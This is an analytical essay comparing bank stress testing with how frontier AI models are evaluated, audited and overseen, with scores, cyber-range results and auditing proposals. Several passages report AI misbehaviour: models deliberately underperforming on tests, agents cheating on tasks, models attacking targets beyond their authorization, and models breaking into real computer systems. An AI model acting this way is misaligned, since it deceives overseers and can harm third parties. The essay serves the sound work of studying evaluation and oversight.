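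The Bank Policy Institute and the American Bankers Association welcomed the rules and said openness would make the tests more accurate. There is no evidence yet for or against either side's prediction, because the Federal Reserve has not set any buffers under the new system.

### Two alternative designs

Barr would separate the stress test from the capital requirement. Most banks would have a fixed buffer of 2.5 percent, and banks with large trading businesses would have a higher one based on their trading risks. The test would again be mainly a tool for supervisors, who could run several scenarios and revise their models quickly. Barr argues that the legal case for public comment on the models would disappear if the test no longer set a legal requirement.

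Fixed buffers would, however, fit individual banks less well. Barr would let the Federal Reserve impose a higher requirement on a single bank in exceptional cases, based on the test results and other evidence. Banks might challenge those decisions as well. Christopher Appel of Better Markets, a former Federal Reserve official, also wants supervisors to use the test to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions rather than to set capital requirements.

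Schuermann, now at the consulting firm Oliver Wyman, concentrates on the test itself. He and Natasha Sarin propose using three to five scenarios and basing each bank's result on the average of its two worst. This would make it less useful to hedge against a single scenario. Suppose a bank's capital ratio falls by 3.0, 2.4, 1.8 and 1.0 points in four scenarios, so the two worst average 2.7. If a cheap hedge cuts the first figure to 1.5, the two worst become 2.4 and 1.8, which average 2.1. The hedge reduces the measured fall by 0.6 points, compared with 1.5 points if the first scenario had been the only one.

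Schuermann recommends that supervisors and banks run separate models at the same time and learn from the differences. He also favors reverse stress tests, in which a bank starts from a given loss and works out what could cause it. The European Central Bank chose this method for geopolitical risk and asked banks for plausible events that would cost them three percentage points of capital. Because each bank has to supply its own scenario, it cannot prepare by copying the supervisor's, but the answers are harder to compare across banks.

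Running more scenarios takes more work, which Schuermann would offset by using simpler models with less documentation. He doubts that complicated models are as precise as they look, since they have to predict rare events from limited experience. He does not insist on cutting the link between the tests and capital requirements, but he accepts that supervisors owe banks a fuller explanation of their models if they use them to set those requirements directly.

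## AI since 2023: the search for comparable measurements

AI developers test their systems for dangerous abilities before release, but each largely picks its own tests and conditions. This puts them in much the same position as the banks before SCAP, whose own stress tests nobody could compare. A common form like SCAP's might help, though AI scores depend on test conditions in ways that loan losses do not.

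### What a capability assessment measures

A capability assessment tests what an AI system can do, especially in dangerous areas such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Testers can't let a system attack a real power company, so they use safer substitutes. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes four steps. Evaluators work out how the system could cause harm, design proxy tasks that require similar skills, such as breaking into a simulated network, and then try to get the system to do those tasks. If it succeeds, the developer delays the release or takes some other precaution.

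If a system fails a proxy task, a test that stands in for a real attack, the developer usually concludes that it can't carry out the attack. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this assumes any system capable of the attack could also do the proxy task, and that the testers brought out the system's best performance, which researchers call elicitation. A system may fail only because it had poor instructions or too little time.

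The test setup consists of the tools, instructions, computing budget and number of attempts that a system gets. The number of attempts alone can change a score greatly. Suppose a system has a 10 percent chance of breaking into a network each time it tries. If one developer reports the success rate for a single try, and another counts a success when any of ten independent tries works, the same system scores 10 percent with the first developer and 65 percent with the second (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65).

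Banks' estimates also depended on assumptions, but the mortgages themselves did not, and borrowers would eventually either pay or default. An AI system's score exists only for a particular test setup. In *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations*, a paper from the US standards agency NIST and Carnegie Mellon University, Choong, Greene and colleagues (2026) describe many current comparisons as "apples-to-oranges". They think true comparability may be extremely hard to reach in practical use because so many organizations tailor tests to their own needs.

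### One puzzle test, several rankings

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small computer games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The player sees a grid of colored squares and gets no rules or stated goal. The score compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with the number people needed when they first saw the game. A score of 100 percent means the system matched or beat the human figure on every level. The games test reasoning rather than dangerous capabilities, but the published details show how much the testing setup can affect a score.

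GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI released in July, has had at least three very different scores on the public games.

| Setup | Score |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize's standard setup | 13.3% |
| The same games with two settings changed by OpenAI | 38.3% |
| Schema, software built by outside researchers | 95.4% |

The standard setup for the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that when the company's researchers kept the reasoning and had the model summarize old material instead of dropping it, the score nearly tripled and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

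Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, went much further. With Schema, a model writes each game's rules as a program, checks the program against what has happened so far and uses it to plan. They also reran any game that scored below 80 at a higher effort setting and kept the better result, so part of the gain may come from the second try. All three tests used the same model.

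By November the setup also decided which company came first.

| | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

On the standard setup, Fable leads Astra by 11 points. With software adapted to each company's models, Astra leads Fable by 2 points, and Google's model almost catches up with both. Most of these figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Fable's adapted score comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, a table that lists one score per model but not the setup used. The scores it lists for the other two models are their adapted scores, so Fable's is probably adapted too.

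A reader of that table could easily misjudge how fast AI is improving. It lists 7.78 percent for GPT-5.6 in July and 99.95 percent for GPT-6 in September, but the July score comes from the standard setup and the September score from an adapted one. On the standard setup alone, OpenAI's best score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, which is still an enormous gain for two months but 37 points smaller than the table suggests. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave prominence only to the 99.95 percent score, while The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* presented it alongside the 62.7 percent score.

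OpenAI argued in July that tests should use the settings its customers use. ARC Prize replied that one standardized approach keeps the comparison fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. When ARC Prize tested GPT-6, it decided to publish results from both the standardized setup and OpenAI's preferred one. It did so because the first shows how models compare under identical conditions and the second shows how well each performs with the features its developer built for it, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

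The higher score should carry more weight in an assessment of danger, because an attacker will use whatever software works best. But a company with more engineers can adapt its software further, and an outsider would mistake the higher score for evidence of a better model. Publishing both scores shows how much of the higher score comes from the setup, much as a supervisor in 2009 could compare a bank's own loss rate with the common range.

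### Running one test on everybody's models

If one tester runs a test on every company's models, at least the questions and scoring are the same. OpenAI and Anthropic did something similar in mid-2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. In one of OpenAI's tests, Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the factual questions, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes. Which company's models did better depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, and people can reasonably disagree about that. Each company also knew its own models better than its competitor's and could probably get better results from them.

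Government institutes have studied the more basic question of whether two competent teams get the same result from the same model. In November 2024, institutes from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore led a joint exercise on Llama 3.1, a Meta model that anyone can download. This first round highlighted how small differences in method can affect results. A wider group held two more rounds in 2025, which included tests in more languages and tests of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own).

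The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has gone furthest in applying the same cyber tests to models from different developers. It was founded in 2023 and has studied more than 30 advanced systems. Its cyber ranges are simulated computer networks in which a model has to carry out a whole multi-step attack without human help. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of these attacks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the second. Because both models attacked the same network, the result is good evidence that they had similar abilities. It is weaker evidence of how they would perform against real companies, because the ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

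In December 2026 AISI reported results from its hardest range in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. With their safeguards off, both models broke into the network in every completed run, and GPT-6.2 Astra did so at a median cost of $168. GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. AISI also disclosed that a setup error had given the models more initial access than it intended.

The error should not affect the comparison between the two Astra models if both had the same extra access. But a competitor's model tested next month on the corrected network would face a harder task, so a lower score might not mean it was less capable. Because AISI disclosed the error, a later tester can either rerun the older models or deliberately reproduce it.

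Other evaluators use their own tests, and their results cannot be converted into AISI's. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares how often GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra succeed at finding and exploiting weaknesses in real software and hardware.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Irregular agrees with AISI that the newer model is much stronger. But the older model did slightly better on challenges labeled hard than on those labeled easy, so the difficulty labels are not a reliable scale even within a single test. On a separate set of 22 smaller challenges, Irregular reports that Astra solved 20 at least once. Its average success rate on them could be far lower.

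Behavioral tests can give conflicting results even on whether a new model behaves better or worse than earlier ones. OpenAI's launch announcement described a test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked something outside its authorized target 48 percent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Later that month, AISI reported that in its simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks through software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Both findings may be correct, since the two organizations put the model in different situations, but someone who read only one would think the question more settled than it is.

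Gray Swan, a security company, avoids part of this problem by testing many companies' models on the same scenarios. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, records how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent, while Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 percent and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. The gap between the top and the bottom is too wide for a few odd scenarios to explain, but another 25 scenarios might change the order of the first three.

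In all these exercises, the testers did the work that the banks did in SCAP. Developers did not fill in a common form about their own models for a joint team to check, so the comparison mostly leaves out what they learned from months of using the models internally.

### Could one number do the job?

In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed that companies agree on limits to how capable AI may become, and raise the limits only when safeguards are adequate. Their suggested yardstick was perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads a text in tokens, which are short pieces such as words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the tokens that did come next the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

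perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of that is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. This is the same perplexity as if the model had chosen each token from four equally likely options. A better model has a lower perplexity.

Perplexity is an attractive yardstick because it requires no tools or human judge, it changes smoothly, and companies already calculate a version of it during training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI published a record of how well successive models predicted the company's own code. The evaluation group METR calculated from these data that the prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

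Comparing companies is harder than following one over time. Competitors do not have OpenAI's code, and models from different companies often split text into tokens differently. Suppose Model A splits a passage of 1,000 characters into 250 tokens and has a perplexity of 4, which is 2 bits of uncertainty per token. Model B splits the passage into 200 tokens and has a perplexity of about 5.3, or 2.4 bits per token. Model A has the lower perplexity, but Model B predicts the passage better, because its total uncertainty is 200 × 2.4 = 480 bits and Model A's is 250 × 2 = 500. Companies would therefore need to report bits per character on a text that all of them can use and none has trained on.

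On 4 December, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published his company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to work with OpenAI, but he objected to using perplexity as the measure. He argued that it misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Such training could make a model much better at hacking without making it any better at predicting text.

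The ARC-AGI-3 results support the first of these objections, since GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13 to 95 percent while the model, and therefore its perplexity, stayed the same. Bank supervisors had a similar problem with the tier 1 ratio, from which investors could learn little about the losses to come. Perplexity might still be an early sign that a company's next model will be unusually strong and needs closer testing.

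### A draft form

Several groups have proposed standard ways to report on AI models. STREAM (2025) is a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological dangers, meant to give outsiders enough detail to judge how rigorous a test was. The European Union's model documentation form, part of its 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, mainly covers how a developer built and distributes a model, including the data, computing power and energy used. Choong and colleagues designed a worksheet on which people who work in an industry describe how they use AI. Its six headings are the use, the sector, the users, the intended outcomes, the expected good and bad effects, and the measures of success. The team expanded an initial six uses in finance into 107 detailed test scenarios.

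A form modeled on SCAP's would mostly record the conditions behind each score. The table below lists nine fields, eight for the conditions and one for the score, alongside their closest counterparts in SCAP. It uses ARC Prize's account of its September test of GPT-6 Astra as an example.

| Field | Closest counterpart in SCAP | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version and date | Balance sheet of 31 December 2008 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Same |
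| Safeguards | No credit for planned cost cuts or safer lending | Not given | Not given |
| Tools and memory | One scenario for all banks | No tools; notes the model chose to keep | Private reasoning kept; long records summarized |
| Budget | Losses over two years | Maximum effort, $26,098 | High effort, $18,817 |
| Attempts | One estimate per scenario | Not given | Not given |
| Elicitation | Evidence for any loss rate outside the common range | Same minimal software for every company | Features designed by the developer |
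| Human baseline | Loss rates in earlier recessions | Median actions of people who finished each level | Same |
| Uncertainty | None published for each bank | Not given | Not given |
| Score | Losses and capital | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The gaps matter less for a puzzle game than they would for a cyberattack, and safeguards are the clearest example. A test with safeguards on estimates what an ordinary customer could make the system do, while a test with them off estimates what someone could do after stealing the model or getting around its restrictions. OpenAI specified in its announcement that GPT-5.6 Sol's 48 percent was "without production safeguards" but attached no such condition to GPT-6 Astra's zero. If there were a field for safeguards, readers would not have to guess whether the two figures are comparable.

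A larger reasoning budget does not always raise a model's score or its cost. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent at maximum effort, 17.5 percent at low effort and 35.2 percent with no extra reasoning. Maximum effort also cost the least, presumably because better reasoning about a game leads to fewer wasted moves. With the adapted setup, every effort level scored between 96.7 and 99.9 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 took the ARC-AGI-3 record in July with 30.2 percent, but its best score might have been higher. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) notes that the testing window was too short to try more than one effort level.

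A human baseline also needs more than a single number. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set its 100 percent mark at the median number of actions taken by those who completed a level, leaving out people who gave up. OpenAI estimated that the average tester would have scored only 48 percent on the same scale, so a model scoring 60 percent would be well above the average tester but well below the 100 percent mark. Access to tools further complicates the comparison with humans. In a separate trial, GPT-6 Astra could run its own code and wrote maze solvers and planning programs for individual games. ARC Prize pointed out that its human testers had no such help.

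The uncertainty field would show when a ranking means little. If a system succeeds at 12 of 20 tasks, its score is 60 percent, but chance alone could easily have put it anywhere between about 40 and 80 percent, so a competitor with 14 successes is not clearly better. AISI has released a tool called optstop that keeps running a test where the results are still uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough, so testers can use their computing power where more results would be useful.

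Elicitation is the hardest field to fill in honestly, because nobody can prove that a better setup doesn't exist. A developer could at least state who tried to improve the score, for how long and by what methods. It could also report two sets of results, as the banks did for SCAP's two scenarios, one using a setup common to all developers and the other using the strongest setup it knows. An outside team could then rerun a sample of the tests and try to beat the developer's scores. A developer that reported much weaker abilities than its competitors found in similar models would have to explain why, as a bank had to justify an unusually low loss rate.

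### Scores without dollars

SCAP's supervisors could add a bank's credit card losses to its mortgage losses because both were in dollars, then compare the total with its capital. Scores on cyberattack and biology tests have no common unit, so they can't be added this way. Bank supervisors also had decades of data on defaults. Judge notes in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing* that a bank regulator has a model for working out how a bank would fare. There is no established model for converting an AI system's test score into expected harm.

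Results can still be compared within a single category without being combined into an overall total. Much of the useful work in 2009 was done this way, with one team comparing nineteen mortgage portfolios. Cyber tests could likewise have their own unit. AISI uses a "time horizon", based on how long a human expert would need for the tasks a model can complete. A model that succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks that take an expert two hours has a time horizon of two hours at 80 percent reliability.

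Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's February 2026 estimate that this horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months, compared with 8 months in its previous estimate. At the newer rate, the horizon would grow almost sixfold in a year, rather than less than threefold. The unit is easy to understand and applies to any developer's model, but the measured horizon depends on the test setup. AISI's estimate assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, and a higher limit could give a longer horizon. Another possible unit is the cost of a successful attack, such as the $168 on AISI's hardest range, though this will fall when computing gets cheaper even if the models stay the same.

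The lack of loss history is a harder problem. The agencies faced a milder form of it with mortgages in 2009 and used more detailed data to compensate. AI researchers can run controlled trials of how much a model helps people with a harmful task, and can collect records of real attacks, but this evidence is still far from a loss rate. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes AISI's findings as results of controlled tests, not an assessment of real-world risk. For now, a common form could show which of two models is better at breaking into a simulated network, but not how much damage either would do.

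### Models and tests that go out of date

The agencies took 71 days from starting work on SCAP to publishing the results. A bank's mortgages change much less in that time than an AI developer's models can. An exercise of the same length that began when OpenAI's GPT-6 came out on 2 September 2026 would have reported on 12 November, after the release of GPT-6.1 Sol and five days before ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2.

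Much of SCAP's time went on designing the forms, collecting loan data and arguing over estimates. Once an AI test exists, testers can run it on a new model much more quickly and automate most of the routine work. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that every finding should include the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when they no longer hold. For example, if a developer changed a model's safeguards, the results obtained with safeguards on would lapse, but those obtained without them would remain valid.

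Tests also become less useful as models improve. The best verified ARC-AGI-3 score rose from 0.51 percent in March to 99.9 percent in September, and a test cannot rank the leading models if they all score nearly 100 percent. ARC Prize is working on a successor. Testers can link the old and new scales if they run some older models on each new test, much as AISI's result for GPT-5.6 Sol gives readers a point of comparison for the Astra models. Bank supervisors rewrite their scenario every year, but they can still measure the results in dollars.

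### Training towards the test

A developer that knows a test's questions can train a model to answer them without making it more capable in general, much as some banks bought hedges that helped only in the stress test. If the test measures dangerous abilities, the developer might instead want a low score. It could train the model to refuse or fail the tasks on a known test while leaving the underlying skill intact.

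Testers can publish the form and the scoring rules while keeping the questions secret. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reports record-high scores only on tasks it has not made public, to reduce the risk that systems have trained on them. The questions can't stay completely secret when a model runs on its developer's computers, because the developer can see each one as it arrives. Testers therefore need a supply of new tasks, and their reports should say which tasks have been used before.

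SCAP used a fixed balance sheet date. AI testers could add a similar protection by making developers submit a fixed version of a model before the testers pick the tasks. This works for one round, but a developer can still use what it learns to prepare its next model, as banks have done in the yearly tests. Only new tasks of a different kind can limit that.

### Systems that behave differently when tested

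Unlike the mortgages in a bank stress test, an AI system may detect signs that it is being tested. Barnett and Thiergart list deliberate underperformance by a model among the reasons a low score may not show a lack of ability. In 2024, they saw no way to justify assuming that testers had found everything a model could do on its own. Even if a standard form made the test setups the same, all the scores recorded on it could still be misleadingly low.

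Comparing models gives testers some chance of noticing when one is holding back. AISI has found that cyber skills tend to emerge as a by-product of general progress in programming and in working independently. If a model programs as well as its competitors but is far worse at hacking, its training data might have included little about security, or it might be hiding its ability. Testers could then use methods that do not depend on the model's cooperation, such as briefly training it further on similar tasks to see whether the missing skill suddenly appears. They could also check the developer's records of ordinary use, where the model is less likely to treat a task as a test.

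Comparing models would catch one that differs from its peers, but it would miss the problem if every leading model held back to a similar degree. Comparing banks had the same weakness, which the agencies' industry-wide loss estimates partly protected against. The nearest equivalent for AI would be evidence from outside the tests, such as real attacks that used AI. Developers hold much of that evidence.

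## AI since 2025: who would assess, with what powers, and what would be published

A common form for AI tests would be of little use if the strongest developers declined to fill it in. In 2009 the agencies could make nineteen banks take part. They could also read the records behind the banks' answers, change those answers and require the weak banks to raise capital. Nobody in the United States has comparable powers over AI developers. As of December 2026, outside assessment of the leading companies depends mostly on promises and private agreements, along with a few state laws that are new or not yet in force.

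### Who has to take part

SCAP covered every US-owned bank above a fixed size. If participation had been voluntary, the banks with the most to hide would have been the most likely to stay out.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the closest thing to a national rule for AI ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general). The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and behavior, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire an outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this.

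The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as industry self-regulation with a vague reference to future laws. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters it was only "a start".

It also had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed.

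| By | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Set up an in-house safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls, and try to have independent board members review whether the company is keeping to the accord |

Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The standards could be a bigger problem for comparing companies. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, refers to "minimum internal standards". If each company writes its own, six auditors could find that six companies each meet their own standards, and nobody could tell which company was the most careful.

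Neither Microsoft nor Amazon signed the accord, and neither did any Chinese developer.

Government testing is voluntary too, so a company that expects an awkward result can decline. In August 2024 the US standards agency NIST announced agreements that gave its AI institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before and after release. The UK's AISI also tests models that companies agree to provide. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026), an executive order of 2 June 2026 lets companies submit their most powerful models for federal review up to 30 days before release.

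State and European laws do impose duties. The table draws on The Paypers' November 2026 article *New York RAISE Act*, the law firm Morrison Foerster's July 2026 note *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, and the EU's AI Act.

| Law | Applies from | Main duties for the largest developers |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
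| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar to the other two states, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | August 2025 for general-purpose models | Test the most powerful models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents |

Only the Illinois law requires a yearly outside audit, and that requirement starts more than three years after NIST's first testing agreements. A framework is a company's own account of how it will handle danger, so a published framework is closer to the banks' internal stress tests than to SCAP.

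New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This threshold is easy to check, as was SCAP's threshold of $100 billion in assets. But a bank's size was a fair guide to how much damage its failure would do, and revenue is a weaker guide to the danger from AI because a small company can build a dangerous model before it has many customers. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. This measure is more closely related to danger than revenue is, but it becomes less informative as developers learn to get more from the same computing power.

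Congress has three major AI proposals before it, and none is law. According to Transformer's December 2026 article *The strongest AI bills yet*, each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in place. They differ in what they would require of developers.

| Proposal | Distinctive features |
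|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for harm to third parties from a model's unintended actions, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to bank supervision, with examiners who work on site. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start. In 2009, the agencies finished the whole test in less than three months because they already had the examiners and the legal powers.

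### What access changes

Bank examiners can see loan files that investors cannot. AI evaluators have begun to get similar access at Anthropic, and the results show that someone who reads only a company's public documents can miss a lot.

In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report with some passages removed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined part of the internal version for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). In that part, Anthropic argues that there is little risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their developer did not intend.

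The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted its methods would have detected a higher risk. Based on examples left out of the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

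Someone who read only the public version could therefore have reached the right conclusion for the wrong reasons. The reasons matter for the next model, because risk that is low due to good monitoring may stay low as models improve, while risk that is low because the models are weak rises with every improvement.

The review was still limited because METR worked only from Anthropic's own document. It could judge the argument but could not search for evidence the company had left out. In Europe's 2014 bank review, checking loan files more than doubled the measured capital shortfall, but a reviewer who sees only a finished report has no equivalent files to check. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or remove passages, though it removed nothing and METR did not change its conclusions.

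Another METR team had much more access. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the team agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought these models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

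Part of the disagreement concerned Anthropic's estimate of the speed-up from AI, which its public report put below a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under 2 and called it more likely too high than too low, but also said the company might plausibly exceed 2 overall. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Both phrases are accurate, but "roughly two" is more likely to make readers ask whether the company is close to a limit.

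Having to hand over records can also help a company find its own mistakes. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems. In August, before METR had reviewed anything, staff assembling transcripts for it noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

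### Guests and supervisors

Amodei promised in September to give outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic, and cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. In October the company started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to the Japanese news report 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, the team has six people and Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis.

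Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison with banks. He argues that METR has too few staff and lacks independence, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that an accountant with such close ties would usually have to give up the audit.

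He is right about authority. A bank cannot dismiss its examiners, and an examiner who finds a serious weakness can start a process that ends in an order to fix it. METR can publish a criticism, but Anthropic decides what to do about it. An outside assessor without an examiner's authority can still learn a lot if it has good access, as the monitoring examples and the fourth break-in show. The main weakness of this arrangement is that a company under pressure could end the access just when outsiders most need it.

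European law goes further. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself or through independent experts, demand access to it, and fine a developer that refuses. Under the Act's original timetable, those enforcement powers began in August 2026. PPC Land reports that in June, before it could demand access, the Commission confirmed an agreement with Anthropic for access to Mythos, a model that had caused concern in Washington and Brussels.

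### One team for all the companies

SCAP's subject teams looked at the same kind of loan at all nineteen banks, which is how they noticed which estimates were out of line. Six AI companies with six separate auditors would not produce this comparison, however good each auditor was.

METR has tried something closer to a horizontal review. Over four weeks in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside a company could start operating outside its control. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), none of the four had removed anything important to the conclusions except where the report noted it. The pilot shows that competitors will sometimes let the same evaluator assess them at the same time, though these four were free to refuse.

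Comparing companies can raise questions that even months inside one of them would not. METR measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving with an index that combines many tests. Bot Mutiny reports that scores since October 2025 had grown 1.9 times as fast as before with Anthropic's models alone, and 1.4 times as fast with models from all developers included. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that other companies might tune their models more closely to the tests. Someone with similar access to the other companies could find out which explanation is right.

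The federal government would struggle to assemble a joint team today. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the AI task force, with three vice chairs. Curi (2026) writes in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that the task force has to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". The bank agencies also quarrelled in 2009, but they worked in the same field and had trained examiners to send. SCAP had more than 150 people for nineteen banks, or about eight per bank, as well as the knowledge resident examiners had built up over years. By comparison, METR had two and a half people at Anthropic, studying a single subject.

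Brundage and colleagues propose private auditors instead, partly because they doubt that governments can build up enough expertise quickly. If one organization lacks the skills, several could form a consortium. They define four levels of assurance, the lowest of which is the best current practice, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. They recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At that level, auditors would have more access and examine the whole company. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels unachievable with present methods.

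Private auditors have an incentive to be lenient if the company they audit chooses and pays them. Before the financial crisis, issuers of mortgage securities paid the agencies that rated those securities, and a few large issuers brought in much of the business. The agencies gave high ratings to securities that later failed. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms that stop a company from shopping for a friendly opinion, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modeled on the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment from Anthropic for its autumn work apart from free use of the company's models. That removes one source of pressure, but yearly audits of a whole industry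 would be hard to fund this way.

There is a case for a strong public body instead. The Federal Reserve could begin SCAP without a new law, and Congress does not set its budget. The small agency that tested Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had to use a scenario written into law, and missed the mortgage crisis. The European Central Bank's 2014 review was stricter than the earlier tests, in which national supervisors checked their own banks. These cases are only suggestive, because the successful tests also had more money behind them. An independent AI agency would also start without the decades of records that the Federal Reserve had on banks.

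### Publishing by company

In 2009 the agencies published their stress test method and, two weeks later, the results, including each named bank's losses. American practice on AI has so far been the opposite. In August 2026 officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others at the White House to review a framework for evaluating models. Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that the government would keep it private. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller developers were unhappy about this. Under the September accord, auditors report to a committee of the company's board, and none of the accord's four layers includes a public report.

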